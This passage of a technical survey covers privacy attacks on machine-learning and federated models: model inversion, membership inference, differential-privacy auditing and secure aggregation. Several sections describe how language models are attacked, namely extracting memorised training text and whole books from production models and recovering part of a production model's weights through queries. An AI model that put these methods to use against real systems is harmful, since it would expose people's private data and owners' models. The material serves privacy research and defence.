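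Like the GAN attack by a client, this attack succeeded partly because each class contained only one person. When Shokri and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose classes are objects such as cats and trucks, the resulting images were unrecognisable. *The Secret Revealer* adds a generative model to the attack and reports high success rates against deep networks. But as in gradient matching, some of the realistic detail may come from the generative model.

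A related attack infers one missing fact about a person. Fredrikson and colleagues studied two decision trees that users had published on BigML, a machine-learning service. One was trained on a lifestyle survey that asked whether people had cheated on their partners. The published trees included the number of training respondents who had followed each path. An attacker who knew someone's other answers could try both possible answers to the sensitive question and use these counts to choose the more likely one. For people in the training data, the attack never wrongly concluded that the answer was yes. It was much less precise for people outside the data, so taking part in the survey put respondents at additional risk.

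### Extracting memorised text

A language model can generate its training data, so an attacker may obtain a record without already having a candidate to test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which a tester takes 100 tokens from a training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50.

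An outside attacker doesn't have the training text, so they have to work out which of the model's outputs are memorised. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They generated many samples, picked out those they suspected were memorised and searched the internet for matches. According to *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, the recovered text included email addresses and Twitter handles. GPT-J's training data are public, so later work could measure how much of it the model had memorised. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of at least 1%.

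Commercial models can also reproduce very long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes tests on four of them. The tests usually began by giving the model the opening of a book, and in most cases it reproduced part of the first chapter almost word for word and then diverged from the original. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. The paper doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise, because it covers few books and conditions. Its results are also weak evidence about private text, because famous novels probably appear many times in web data, in whole or in quotation, while a doctor's note may appear once.

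It would be natural to expect the texts that are easiest to identify as members to be the easiest to extract. Hayes and colleagues found no such link. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely members for a model with 140 million parameters, and 713 of them were indeed members. If the model produces a given continuation with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

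$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

For the most extractable of the 713, a 90% chance of extracting it would have taken over 230,000 attempts, so $q$ was about one in 100,000. Training may make a text a thousand times more probable, which is strong evidence of membership, and still leave it far too improbable for the model to generate. A text that can't be extracted may therefore still be identifiable as training data, and a model may have memorised some texts even if a membership attack on it is weak.

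### Copying the model itself

Model extraction targets the owner's investment rather than the people in the data. For simple models, it can be a matter of solving equations. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the logarithm used in LiRA turns the probability back into the sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation, so $d+1$ suitable queries are enough to recover a model with $d$ features. Suppose a model with two features returns 0.5 for the input (0, 0), 0.73 for (1, 0) and 0.27 for (0, 1). The sums are 0, 1 and −1, so the bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −1. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Wu, Cui and colleagues note in *Inference Attacks* (2024) that the method copied the capabilities of models hosted by BigML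 and Amazon.

Large networks don't reduce to one equation per query, but the last layer of a language model has a similar weakness. It multiplies a hidden vector of $h$ numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A list of scores may have 100,000 entries, but all such lists lie in the same space of at most $h$ dimensions. An attacker who collects more than $h$ lists can find $h$ from their rank, just as *SPEAR* finds the batch size from the rank of a gradient. The attacker can also use these lists to recover the matrix, up to an unknown invertible transformation.

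Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than 20 dollars in queries, they recovered the last-layer matrices of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They couldn't run a copy of either model because they had only one of its many layers. A user who only wants similar behaviour can train a new model on the target's answers without recovering any of its weights.

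A good copy of the model can make other attacks easier. An attacker can compute gradients on the copy without querying the original, which would remove the main obstacle to reconstructing faces from a larger network.

### Federated models after training

All four attacks apply to a federated model, because its users see the same kind of predictions or weights as users of any other model. Federated training may still affect how much the model memorises. Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020). They inserted canaries, made-up sentences that can't occur by chance, into a language model's training data and measured how strongly the finished model favoured them.

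The model memorised fewer canaries when training grouped the data by user, as federated learning does, than when it mixed everyone's records at random. FedAvg reduced memorisation further, and differential privacy at the level of whole users reduced it most. One plausible reason is that a canary held by a single user influences only the rounds that user joins, and averaging then dilutes its effect. If so, the benefit should be smaller in a federation of a few hospitals that join every round. The results come from tests with made-up sentences in one kind of language model, so they don't give a general rate of leakage for federated models.

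Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Res-MIA*, tested a finished federated model directly. Ten clients with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each trained a ResNet-18 with FedAvg. The attacker could only query the final model, and had no shadow models and no similar data. The attack rests on the idea that a model recognises training images partly by their fine details:

1. Query the model with the image $x_0$ and note the predicted class $y$ and the confidence $f_y(x_0)$.
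2. Halve the image's resolution by averaging neighbouring pixels, enlarge it to its original size, and query again.
3. Repeat until only one average colour is left, which takes five steps for these images.
4. Compute the average loss of confidence per step. A large loss suggests a member.

$$S(x_0) = \frac{f_y(x_0) - f_y(x_5)}{5}$$

| Attack | AUC | False-positive rate when finding 80% of members |
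|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predictions | 0.68 | 45% |
| Loss | 0.75 | 38% |
| Res-MIA | 0.88 | 19% |

Members from every client were about equally exposed, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.89, but the clients' data were similar. The attack doesn't show which client held an image. Its false-positive rate is also too high to pick out individuals from a large population. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, the attack wrongly labels about 24 non-members as members for each member it correctly identifies. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki don't report results at very low false-positive rates.

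The formula is hard to reconcile with their finding that the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 when they enlarged the images with smooth interpolation instead of copying pixels. The intermediate confidences cancel out of the score, and the last image is practically the same flat colour either way, so both methods should give almost equal scores. The study also doesn't include a model trained on the same images without federation, so it shows that federated training doesn't prevent leakage from the final model, but not whether federated training increases or reduces that leakage.

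### Can the model stay secret from its clients?

Clients in horizontal training receive the weights, so anyone who controls a client has a complete copy of the model and doesn't need the extraction attacks above. Query limits, rounded confidence scores and monitoring for suspicious requests don't protect against this person, who can also pass the copy on. This may be acceptable to a hospital consortium that owns its model jointly. It matters more to a company that invites outsiders to improve a valuable model, and to anyone whose data the weights can expose.

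In their survey, Avent and colleagues discussed two ways to hide the weights. In one, the client trains inside a secure enclave on its own device, and only the enclave can decrypt the model. Many phones lack suitable hardware, and enclaves may be too weak to train a large network. In the other, the server sends weights under homomorphic encryption, which lets a client calculate with numbers it can't read. This is slow for deep networks. The server also holds the key to each client's encrypted update, so the system has to combine the updates before the server can decrypt any of them.

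*Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) proposes a compromise for large pre-trained models. The owner sends the client a small trainable part of the model and a compressed, less accurate stand-in for the rest. The client trains the small part using the stand-in and returns it, and the owner inserts it into the full model. The client never receives the full weights but does get some of the model's abilities, because training works well only if the stand-in behaves somewhat like the original.

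Google's new Gboard system avoids sending out intermediate models, but anyone who fully compromises a phone can still access a finished model that runs on it.

### Predictions in vertical federated learning

Because vertical parties have to cooperate on every prediction, they face a leak that horizontal training doesn't have. Suppose a bank and a retailer jointly predict whether a customer will repay a loan. The bank contributes a feature $a$, the retailer contributes a feature $s$ that it wants to keep private, and the bank receives the prediction. If the model is a logistic regression and the bank knows all its weights, it has one equation with one unknown:

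$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.5a + 2s - 1$$

For a customer with $a = 2$ and a predicted probability of 0.88, the left side is 2, so $s$ must be 1, and the bank has learned the retailer's exact figure from one ordinary prediction.

Luo, Wu and colleagues described this attack in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2021). A prediction over $c$ classes gives $c - 1$ independent equations, because the probabilities must sum to one. The bank can therefore generally recover up to $c-1$ of the retailer's features exactly. If there are more unknown features, it can only narrow down their values. In a decision tree, the predicted class and the bank's own features rule out some of the paths, and the remaining paths limit the retailer's possible values. For neural networks, the attacker collects many predictions and trains a generator to guess the missing features.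 This works better if the missing features are correlated with those the attacker already knows.

This attack assumes that the attacker knows the whole trained model, which is a strong assumption because a party may see only its own part. If the assumption holds, cryptography that protects the joint calculation doesn't help, because the bank works from the result it is entitled to receive. Unlike the other attacks, this one exposes the customers about whom the bank requests a prediction, even if their records weren't used in training.

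## How much more does watching training reveal?

Whoever watches training can usually run every attack that a user of the finished model can, and can also study what passed between the clients and the server in each round. The two leaks differ in several ways:

| | Training-time leakage | Inference-time leakage |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | Updates, aggregates and intermediate models | The finished model's answers or weights |
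| How often | Every round, up to thousands of times | One model, often with unlimited queries |
| How many records share an observation | One client's batch or dataset for an update; all of the round's clients for an aggregate | All records from all rounds |
| Does it point to a client? | An update does; an aggregate points only to the group | Usually not, unless the record itself does |
| Does the model have to memorise the record? | Not for attacks on updates and aggregates | Yes, at least slightly |
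| Who can attack | The server, other clients, and intruders at either | Anyone who can query the model or get its weights |
| For how long | New observations stop when training stops, but an attacker can keep the old ones | As long as anyone offers access or keeps a copy |

A gradient depends on the records used to compute it, even if their effect on the model soon fades. A user of the finished model can detect a training record only if training on that record still affects the model's outputs. Vertical federated learning is an exception, because its predictions can expose a customer's features directly.

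An observer of many rounds can also follow trends. For example, FTA, an attack that Bai and colleagues tested, measures how steeply a record's loss or the model's confidence changes from round to round. However, Suri and colleagues' handwriting study showed that seeing the models from more rounds doesn't always help.

*FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene-expression data, treats leakage during training separately from leakage through the released model. Only the server can exploit the statistics that clients exchange during training, while anyone can attack the released parameters. Each client can run a membership attack on its own records and block the release if the attack works too well. This check protects the client's records from future users of the model, but not from the server, which has already seen the training statistics.

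### Andrew and colleagues' canary clients

In *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) estimated how much an attacker could learn about who took part in training, either by watching the training or by seeing only the finished model. They trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Training took 2,048 rounds with 167 clients each, and each of the 341,000 clients joined one round.

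They used a differentially private version of FedAvg. The server clips each update to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the aggregate. The noise's standard deviation is that maximum length times $z$, the noise multiplier.

To measure leakage, they added 1,000 canary clients:

1. Each canary client picks a random direction and, in its round, sends an update of the maximum length in that direction.
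2. An attacker with only the final model computes the cosine between the model and each canary's update.
3. An attacker who watches training computes the cosine with every round's aggregate and keeps the highest.
4. The researchers compare these cosines with the values expected for canaries that never took part, and convert the difference into an estimate of epsilon.

As in the cosine test for membership, a canary that took no part has a cosine very close to zero, so even a small positive value is evidence that a canary took part.

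| Noise multiplier | Theoretical limit on epsilon | Estimate from all aggregates | Estimate from the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

Even the attacker who watched training saw only aggregates, not individual clients' updates. A server that receives those updates in the clear sees more, because it adds noise only after receiving them.

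An attacker who is 10% sure that someone took part could become at most 92% sure if epsilon is 4.60, and at most 16% sure if it is 0.57. A little noise therefore protected the canaries well against users of the final model. In a separate comparison, a noise multiplier of 0.064 reduced the share of words predicted correctly only slightly, from 25.3% to 24.0%. But at a similar noise level, the estimated epsilon for an observer of all aggregates was still in the hundreds, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

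These figures are estimates for one attack, not bounds on what any attacker could learn. One of them, 382, is above the theoretical limit of 300. Andrew and colleagues also computed 95% confidence lower bounds. At a noise multiplier of 0.0496, these were 6.24 for all aggregates and 1.11 for the final model. Their number of canaries could not produce a value above 6.24, so the true gap may be much larger. At 0.2317, the bounds were 0.41 and 0.31, which alone hardly show a gap.

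Later statistical methods can give tighter lower bounds on epsilon from a single training run. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports bounds close to the known epsilon of several standard mechanisms, where earlier one-run methods had left a wide gap.

Andrew and colleagues argue that their attack is strong because its estimates from all aggregates come close to the theoretical limits when noise is low. This is good evidence that the attack is strong on aggregates, but weaker evidence that it is strong on the final model, where a different attack might find more leakage.

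The estimate of 2.69 probably understates what a server could learn, because a server usually knows who joined which round. The attacker in the experiment didn't know which round a canary had joined and had to pick the highest of 2,048 cosines. At a noise multiplier of 0.2317, a canary stands about 4.3 standard deviations above the noise in its own round, but the highest of 2,048 cosines would reach about 3.4 by chance alone. The theoretical limit of 30 accounts for a server's knowledge of who joined each round.

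A second experiment, on handwritten characters from 3,383 writers, gave similar results. Without noise, the estimates were 48,300 from all aggregates and 5.72 from the final model. With a noise multiplier of 0.16, they were 17.9 and 1.20.

### Why the gap is so large

A simple calculation, which is not from Andrew and colleagues' paper, explains most of the gap. Suppose a client sends the same update, of length one, in $k$ of $T$ rounds. Each round adds independent noise with standard deviation $z$ in every direction, and the final model is the sum of all rounds. The attacker knows the update and measures how far each round's aggregate, or the final sum, extends along the update's direction.

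An attacker who sees every round can ignore the rounds that the client missed. Adding up the other $k$ gives a total of $k$ from the client and noise of $z\sqrt{k}$, so the client stands out by $\sqrt{k}/z$ standard deviations. In the final sum, the client still contributes $k$, but the noise comes from all $T$ rounds and has a standard deviation of $z\sqrt{T}$:

$$\text{every round: } \frac{\sqrt{k}}{z} \qquad\quad \text{final sum: } \frac{k}{z\sqrt{T}} \qquad\quad \text{ratio: } \sqrt{\frac{T}{k}}$$

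If the client takes part in one round out of 2,048 and the noise multiplier is 0.0496, it stands out by about 20 standard deviations in its own round but only 0.45 in the final sum. The first figure converts to an epsilon of about 300, almost exactly the theoretical limit, and the second to 2.0, almost exactly the estimate from the final model. At the two higher noise levels, the calculation gives 0.95 and 0.38 for the final model, somewhat below the measured 1.18 and 0.57. It doesn't cover training without added noise, where only the other clients' updates obscure a canary.

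The ratio depends on how often a client takes part. In one English Gboard model, a phone could join at most 8 of 5,000 rounds. A phone that joins 8 stands out 25 times as clearly to someone who sees every aggregate as to someone who sees only the final sum. For a hospital that joins every round, $k$ equals $T$ and the ratio is 1, so the final sum reveals as much as all the aggregates, as long as the hospital's update always points in the same direction.

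The final model therefore protects a client less as the client takes part in more rounds. A client that joins eight rounds instead of one is eight times as visible in the final sum, but only 2.8 times as visible to an observer of every round. When Andrew and colleagues let canaries take part two, four or eight times, the estimates from the final model rose sharply at each noise level.

### Planting a record instead of an update

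Andrew and colleagues' canaries could send any update, but on a phone with protected client software, an attacker may be able to choose only the training data. In *CANIFE*, Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock (2022) measured leakage under this restriction.

In the attack by Maddock and colleagues, the attacker is a client that designs a single training record, such as an image or a sentence. It uses similar public data to imitate the other clients, then adjusts the record until the record's gradient is nearly perpendicular to their updates and long enough to reach the clipping limit. To test for the record, the attacker takes the dot product of its own update with the noisy aggregate. The researchers froze the model at regular intervals and ran 100 test rounds, half of them with the planted record.

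The estimated epsilon per round was 4 to 5 times lower than the theoretical value. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the estimate for all of training was about 6, compared with a theoretical limit of 50. Maddock and colleagues took this as a sign that the theory overstates practical leakage.

However, at least part of the difference comes from the method. Andrew and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small network that classified pictures of clothing, where the theoretical limit was 34.5. CANIFE's estimate averaged 0.88, which was too low, because a stronger attack gave a lower bound of 1.82. Their own method gave 6.8, which they acknowledge could be too high. CANIFE's figures are low partly because 100 test rounds can't produce an estimate above 3.89 for any single round.

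### Can hiding the intermediate models strengthen the guarantee?

DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, clips each record's gradient and adds noise at every step. Analysts normally compute epsilon by adding up the privacy loss of all steps, as if every intermediate model were public. Many attackers see only the last model, which might justify a smaller epsilon for the same noise.

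Researchers call this the hidden-state setting. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes it from white-box and black-box auditing. In white-box auditing, the attacker sees the intermediate models as well as the final weights. In black-box auditing, the attacker can only plant records before training and observe how the final model responds to them.

Feldman and colleagues gave the first positive answer in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (2018). Two training runs that differ in one record, used at a single step, have slightly different models after that step. If the loss is smooth and convex (roughly bowl-shaped) and the steps are small enough, later steps can't move the models further apart. Each step also adds fresh noise, which makes the difference harder to detect.

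*From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) states that if revealing a step would cause a privacy loss of $\varepsilon$, revealing only the model $m$ steps later causes a loss of about $\varepsilon/m$. The theorem uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant of differential privacy in which the loss grows with the square of the signal, so dividing the loss by $m$ divides the signal by $\sqrt{m}$. This agrees with the simple calculation for a client that joins one round.

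In *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Altschuler and Talwar (2022) extended the idea to records that training uses repeatedly. They proved that, for smooth convex loss functions and weights confined to a bounded region, the privacy loss stops growing after an initial period. Under the usual analysis, the privacy loss keeps growing for as long as training continues.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a training step can increase the distance between two models by a factor of up to $1 + \eta L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, still proved that the privacy loss levels off without convexity, provided that training keeps the weights within a bounded region or pulls them towards zero. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy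 Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, reached a similar result for a bounded region, although the privacy loss levels off later and at a higher value than in the convex case. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) presents the first such analysis for federated learning in general.

These theorems don't answer the question for large networks. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot consider the bounded region and the strong pull towards zero unrealistic for these models. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) adds noise to the loss function instead of to each step, but its proof relies on the structure of generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

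No such theorem can hold for every loss function. In *It's Our Loss*, Annamalai (2024) constructed a loss that makes each training step compute how strongly the previous model indicates that the record was present, and store the result in the next model. The final model then holds the evidence from all the steps, so an attacker who sees only this model can detect the record as reliably as one who saw every step. Nobody would train a useful model with this loss, but a guarantee for all losses would have to cover it.

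### When a record enters every step

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, looked for the strongest attack on an ordinary image classifier after training. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training and never sees an intermediate model. In the simplest version, every gradient the attacker inserts has the maximum length and changes the same single weight. After training, the attacker checks how far that weight has moved.

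The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network and a ResNet. When the planted gradient entered all 250 steps, the attack reached the theoretical limit for someone who sees every intermediate model, so hiding those models added no privacy. Here $k = T$, so the ratio $\sqrt{T/k}$ is 1.

They then inserted the same number of gradients into longer training runs, one every 5 or every 25 steps. The attack fell short of the limit, by more at the wider spacing. The simple calculation predicts this, because the noise from the steps in between weakens the signal by a factor of 2.2 at a spacing of 5 and a factor of 5 at a spacing of 25.

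The calculation assumes that the planted gradient doesn't affect the other records' gradients. To test what happens if it does, Cebere and colleagues simulated a worst case with one planted gradient, at the first step. After that step, the other records' gradients moved the model up if it was above a certain threshold and down if it was below, so a small initial difference could grow.

The final model revealed as much as the first step alone would have when batches were large and there was little noise. With small batches and more noise, it revealed less, but the leakage levelled off over the 25 steps tested instead of falling towards zero. Hiding intermediate models may therefore give neural networks some extra protection in the second case, though less than for convex losses. Cebere and colleagues think real training data is unlikely to amplify a planted gradient as strongly as their simulation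 did.

These results concern planted gradients. A real patient's record produces a gradient whose size and direction change as the model learns, so its traces may not add up as neatly. The experiments show that hiding intermediate models isn't guaranteed to protect a record in every round, but they don't show that a typical patient is equally exposed whether or not those models are hidden.

### Estimating what the last model leaks

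Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose a quick way to estimate the final model's leakage before training. They calculate epsilon as if the loss were linear, so that a record's gradient never changes. Each step includes the record with probability $q$, so the number of times it enters training follows a binomial distribution. The attacker has to distinguish

$$\text{Binomial}(T, q) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T) \quad \text{from} \quad \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T)$$

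where $\sigma$ is the noise at each step. This is the final-sum case from above, with a random count in place of $k$. If every step uses all records, $q$ is 1, and hiding the intermediate models makes no difference.

The table compares this estimate with the standard analysis and with the best result of an actual audit. Gemma 2 is a language model, fine-tuned here on short conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Standard epsilon | Linear estimate | Audit of the final model |
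|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Small batches look much less private under the standard analysis, but batch size hardly affects the linear estimate, the audit results or the quality of the models. Large batches, which developers often choose to get a lower epsilon, may therefore do little for users of the final model.

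Steinke and colleagues constructed counterexamples that leak more than the linear estimate predicts, including one in which the final model stores the history of training, much as in Annamalai's construction. They consider these cases highly contrived, and in their tests on realistic data no attack exceeded the estimate. However, the estimate applies only when the attacker has nothing but the final model. For a federated server or anyone else who sees every aggregate, the standard epsilon still applies.

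Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the leakage that audits can detect. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, they filter out suspicious records during training without weakening the formal guarantee. Audits that planted unusual records and examined the final model then measured an epsilon close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. They suggest that the final model may leak less than the theory allows, or that current audits may miss some of the leakage. Filtering can also exclude genuine but unusual records, though they found only a mild effect on minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

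### Who sees only the finished model?

Modi and colleagues note that a trainer can often limit attackers to the final model by computing all gradients itself and not publishing intermediate models. In ordinary federated learning, the server can't do either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) treats federated learning as an exception to the rule that attackers see only the final model, because federated learning algorithms inherently disclose the intermediate models.

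Andrew and colleagues describe two situations in which an attacker would realistically see only the final model. In one, a company has already collected the data and runs the federated algorithm inside its own data centre. In the other, trusted hardware on the server and the clients hides the intermediate models. The lower estimates also apply to attackers who are ordinary users of the deployed model, in any federation, as long as nobody who took part in training passes on what they saw.

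An attacker with a single phone sees more than the final model but less than every round. If the attacker obtained eight evenly spaced models from Andrew and colleagues' 2,048 rounds, the difference between two neighbouring models would contain the noise of 256 rounds. At a noise multiplier of 0.0496, a canary from one of those rounds would stand out by about 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 in the final model and 20 in its own round.

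Someone who controls many phones gets closer to the full view. If an attacker controlled 2,048 of the 341,000 clients (0.6%) and each joined one random round, the attacker would receive the model in about 63% of rounds. For about 40% of rounds, the attacker would have the model from both before and after the round and could compute that round's aggregate.

A hospital that joins every round needs no extra devices, because it receives every model.

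## Which defences stop which leak?

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading each client's update, which would give it the most detailed view of training. It does not change the aggregates or the finished model, and limiting what those reveal usually requires random noise. Encryption and trusted hardware can hide more of the computation. Other defences alter gradients to make attacks harder, but provide no formal guarantee.

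### How the masks cancel

The most influential secure aggregation protocol comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its own value and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 9:

| Client | Private value | Masks | Value sent |
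|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +1 (shared with B), +1 (shared with C) | 7 |
| B | 7 | −1 (shared with A), +3 (shared with C) | 9 |
| C | 9 | −1 (shared with A), −3 (shared with B) | 5 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

In general, if $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share, client $u$ turns its value $x_u$ into

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

Clients do this for every entry of the update. Real masks can be any number below a large limit $R$, and results wrap round at $R$, so a masked value reveals nothing about the private one. To avoid exchanging millions of masks, each pair agrees only on a short seed, which both clients expand into the same long list of random-looking numbers. The server relays the messages that set up the seeds but can't work out the seeds from them.

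Phones often lose their connection partway through. If C drops out before sending its value, the server receives 7 and 9, which add up to 16 instead of A and B's true total of 12. The extra 4 comes from the masks they share with C. To allow for dropouts, every client splits its secret key into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ clients can rebuild the key together, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. The server collects enough shares of C's key to recompute C's masks, then subtracts the 4.

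This repair creates a new risk if C was only slow and its 5 arrives after the server has learned its masks. The server could then compute 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, which is C's private value. A malicious server could also lie about who had dropped out. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of the seed that generates it, too. The server may ask for shares of a client's key or shares of its second seed, but honest clients never reveal both for the same client.

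Bonawitz and colleagues prove that a passive server working with fewer than $t$ clients learns only the sum of the other clients' values. Protection against a malicious server requires an extra round, in which clients sign the list of clients that haven't dropped out. It also requires a registry of client identities, so that the server can't invent clients. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers each, clients send 1.73 times as much data as they would without protection. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that even perfect cryptography fails if the server sends different models to different clients.

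### What the sum still reveals

Within the sum, the other clients' updates act as noise that hides the target's update. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how well they hide it. A passive server has two candidate updates and must decide which one a client sent, using the aggregate of a single round:

1. It simulates 25,000 client updates to learn their average and how their entries vary together.
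2. It subtracts each candidate from the aggregate, which leaves what the other clients would have had to send.
3. It treats the other clients' total as Gaussian noise and chooses the candidate that makes this remainder more probable.

In each round, 60 to 90 of the 100 clients trained a model with 210 weights on census records. The server could keep its false-positive and false-negative rates as low as 0.5% at the same time. Adding clients improved protection only slightly, and the server did even better against a model with 7,850 weights.

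Larger models leak more because each weight gives the server another number to compare. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the two most distinguishable updates, in standard deviations of the noise from the other clients. For a model with $d$ weights and $n$ other clients, Ngo and colleagues estimate that

$$\Delta \ge 2\sqrt{d/n}$$

Error rates of 0.5% correspond to a $\Delta$ of about 5. By this formula, a keyboard model with 2.4 million weights and 6,500 clients per round would have a $\Delta$ of at least 38, so even thousands of clients can't hide every possible update.

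However, this is a worst-case test. The server already had both candidate updates, and the researchers chose the pair that was easiest to tell apart. A server that wants to know whether a client trained on a particular record doesn't know the client's other records, so it can't compute the two candidates. The experiment shows that secure aggregation gives no strong guarantee, but it doesn't show that a server can detect an ordinary record in a sum of updates.

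A server can also combine sums from many rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses the fact that a linear score of a sum equals the sum of the clients' scores. Suppose a client scores 1 if its data have some property and 0 otherwise. If A and B together score 1, B and C score 0, and A and C score 1, then only A has the property. Real scores are less exact, so the server needs more rounds. The paper still calls secure aggregation indispensable, because it does not reduce accuracy and makes leaks harder to link to a client.

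The protocol also doesn't limit what the final result reveals. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), which combines donors' data from several institutions, therefore tests the released result separately. Its attack measures how closely the released patterns can reproduce a donor's profile, since the patterns tend to fit the donors whose data helped create them better than they fit other people.

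### Clipping, noise and the protected unit

Differential privacy can limit what aggregates and the finished model reveal. Training with it takes two steps. Clipping first shortens any update $u$ that is longer than a limit $C$:

$$u' = u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|u\|}\right)$$

Clipping scales down any client update longer than a limit $C$, so no client can move the sum of the updates by more than $C$. With a limit of 1, for example, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The next step adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the sum, with a standard deviation of $C$ times the noise multiplier $z$. Clipping alone hides little, but it determines how much noise is needed.

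Clipping whole updates protects everything a client contributes. To protect single records instead, the client clips each record's gradient during local training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, calls protecting whole users a natural fit for phones, because each phone usually holds one person's data. Suri and colleagues' handwriting tests suggest that hospitals are harder to protect, because protecting whole clients made the model nearly useless. Protecting single records does little for a patient who has many of them.

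### Who adds the noise?

The answer determines whom the noise protects against. The table uses 6,500 clients and a noise multiplier of 7, the settings of Google's keyboard models, and gives the standard deviation of the noise in each entry:

| Who adds noise | Noise in each client's message | Noise in the average | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client, enough to protect itself | $7C$ | $0.087C$ | Noisy updates |
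| Clients jointly, with secure aggregation | $0.087C$ | $0.0011C$ | A noisy sum |
| The server | None | $0.0011C$ | Exact updates, or an exact sum under secure aggregation |

Noise that the server adds protects clients only from people who see the resulting models, including other clients and users. It can't protect them from the server itself, which has the exact numbers until it adds the noise, or from an intruder who copies the server's memory before then.

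If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, it doesn't have to trust the server, but the average becomes 81 times as noisy (the square root of 6,500). Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FedLoRA*, use this approach to fine-tune language models with LoRA. Each client clips its two thin matrices and adds noise with a standard deviation of at least

$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

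For an epsilon of 1 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, $\sigma$ is about $4.8C$. In a matrix of 4,096 by 8 numbers, the norm of the noise would be nearly 900 times that of the largest update that clipping allows. The formula covers one matrix in one round, and the privacy loss grows with every further release. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues report performance competitive with other federated methods, but readers need the total epsilon over all rounds to interpret any such result.

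Their server also places the clients' matrices side by side instead of averaging them, and sends the whole stack to every client. Each client therefore receives the others' individual matrices, protected only by the noise. Without the noise, every client would see the individual contributions that secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

When clients jointly add noise under secure aggregation, the server never sees an exact sum, and the average is as accurate as if the server had added the noise. But each client's share of the noise is far too small to protect it alone, and attacks with fake clients exploit this. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes such cryptographic schemes as fragile and resource-intensive.

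### Google's keyboard models

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google first deployed a federated language model with a formal differential privacy guarantee in February 2022, to predict the next word for Spanish-speaking Gboard users. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty later models and a rule that all future neural language models for Gboard must have such a guarantee.

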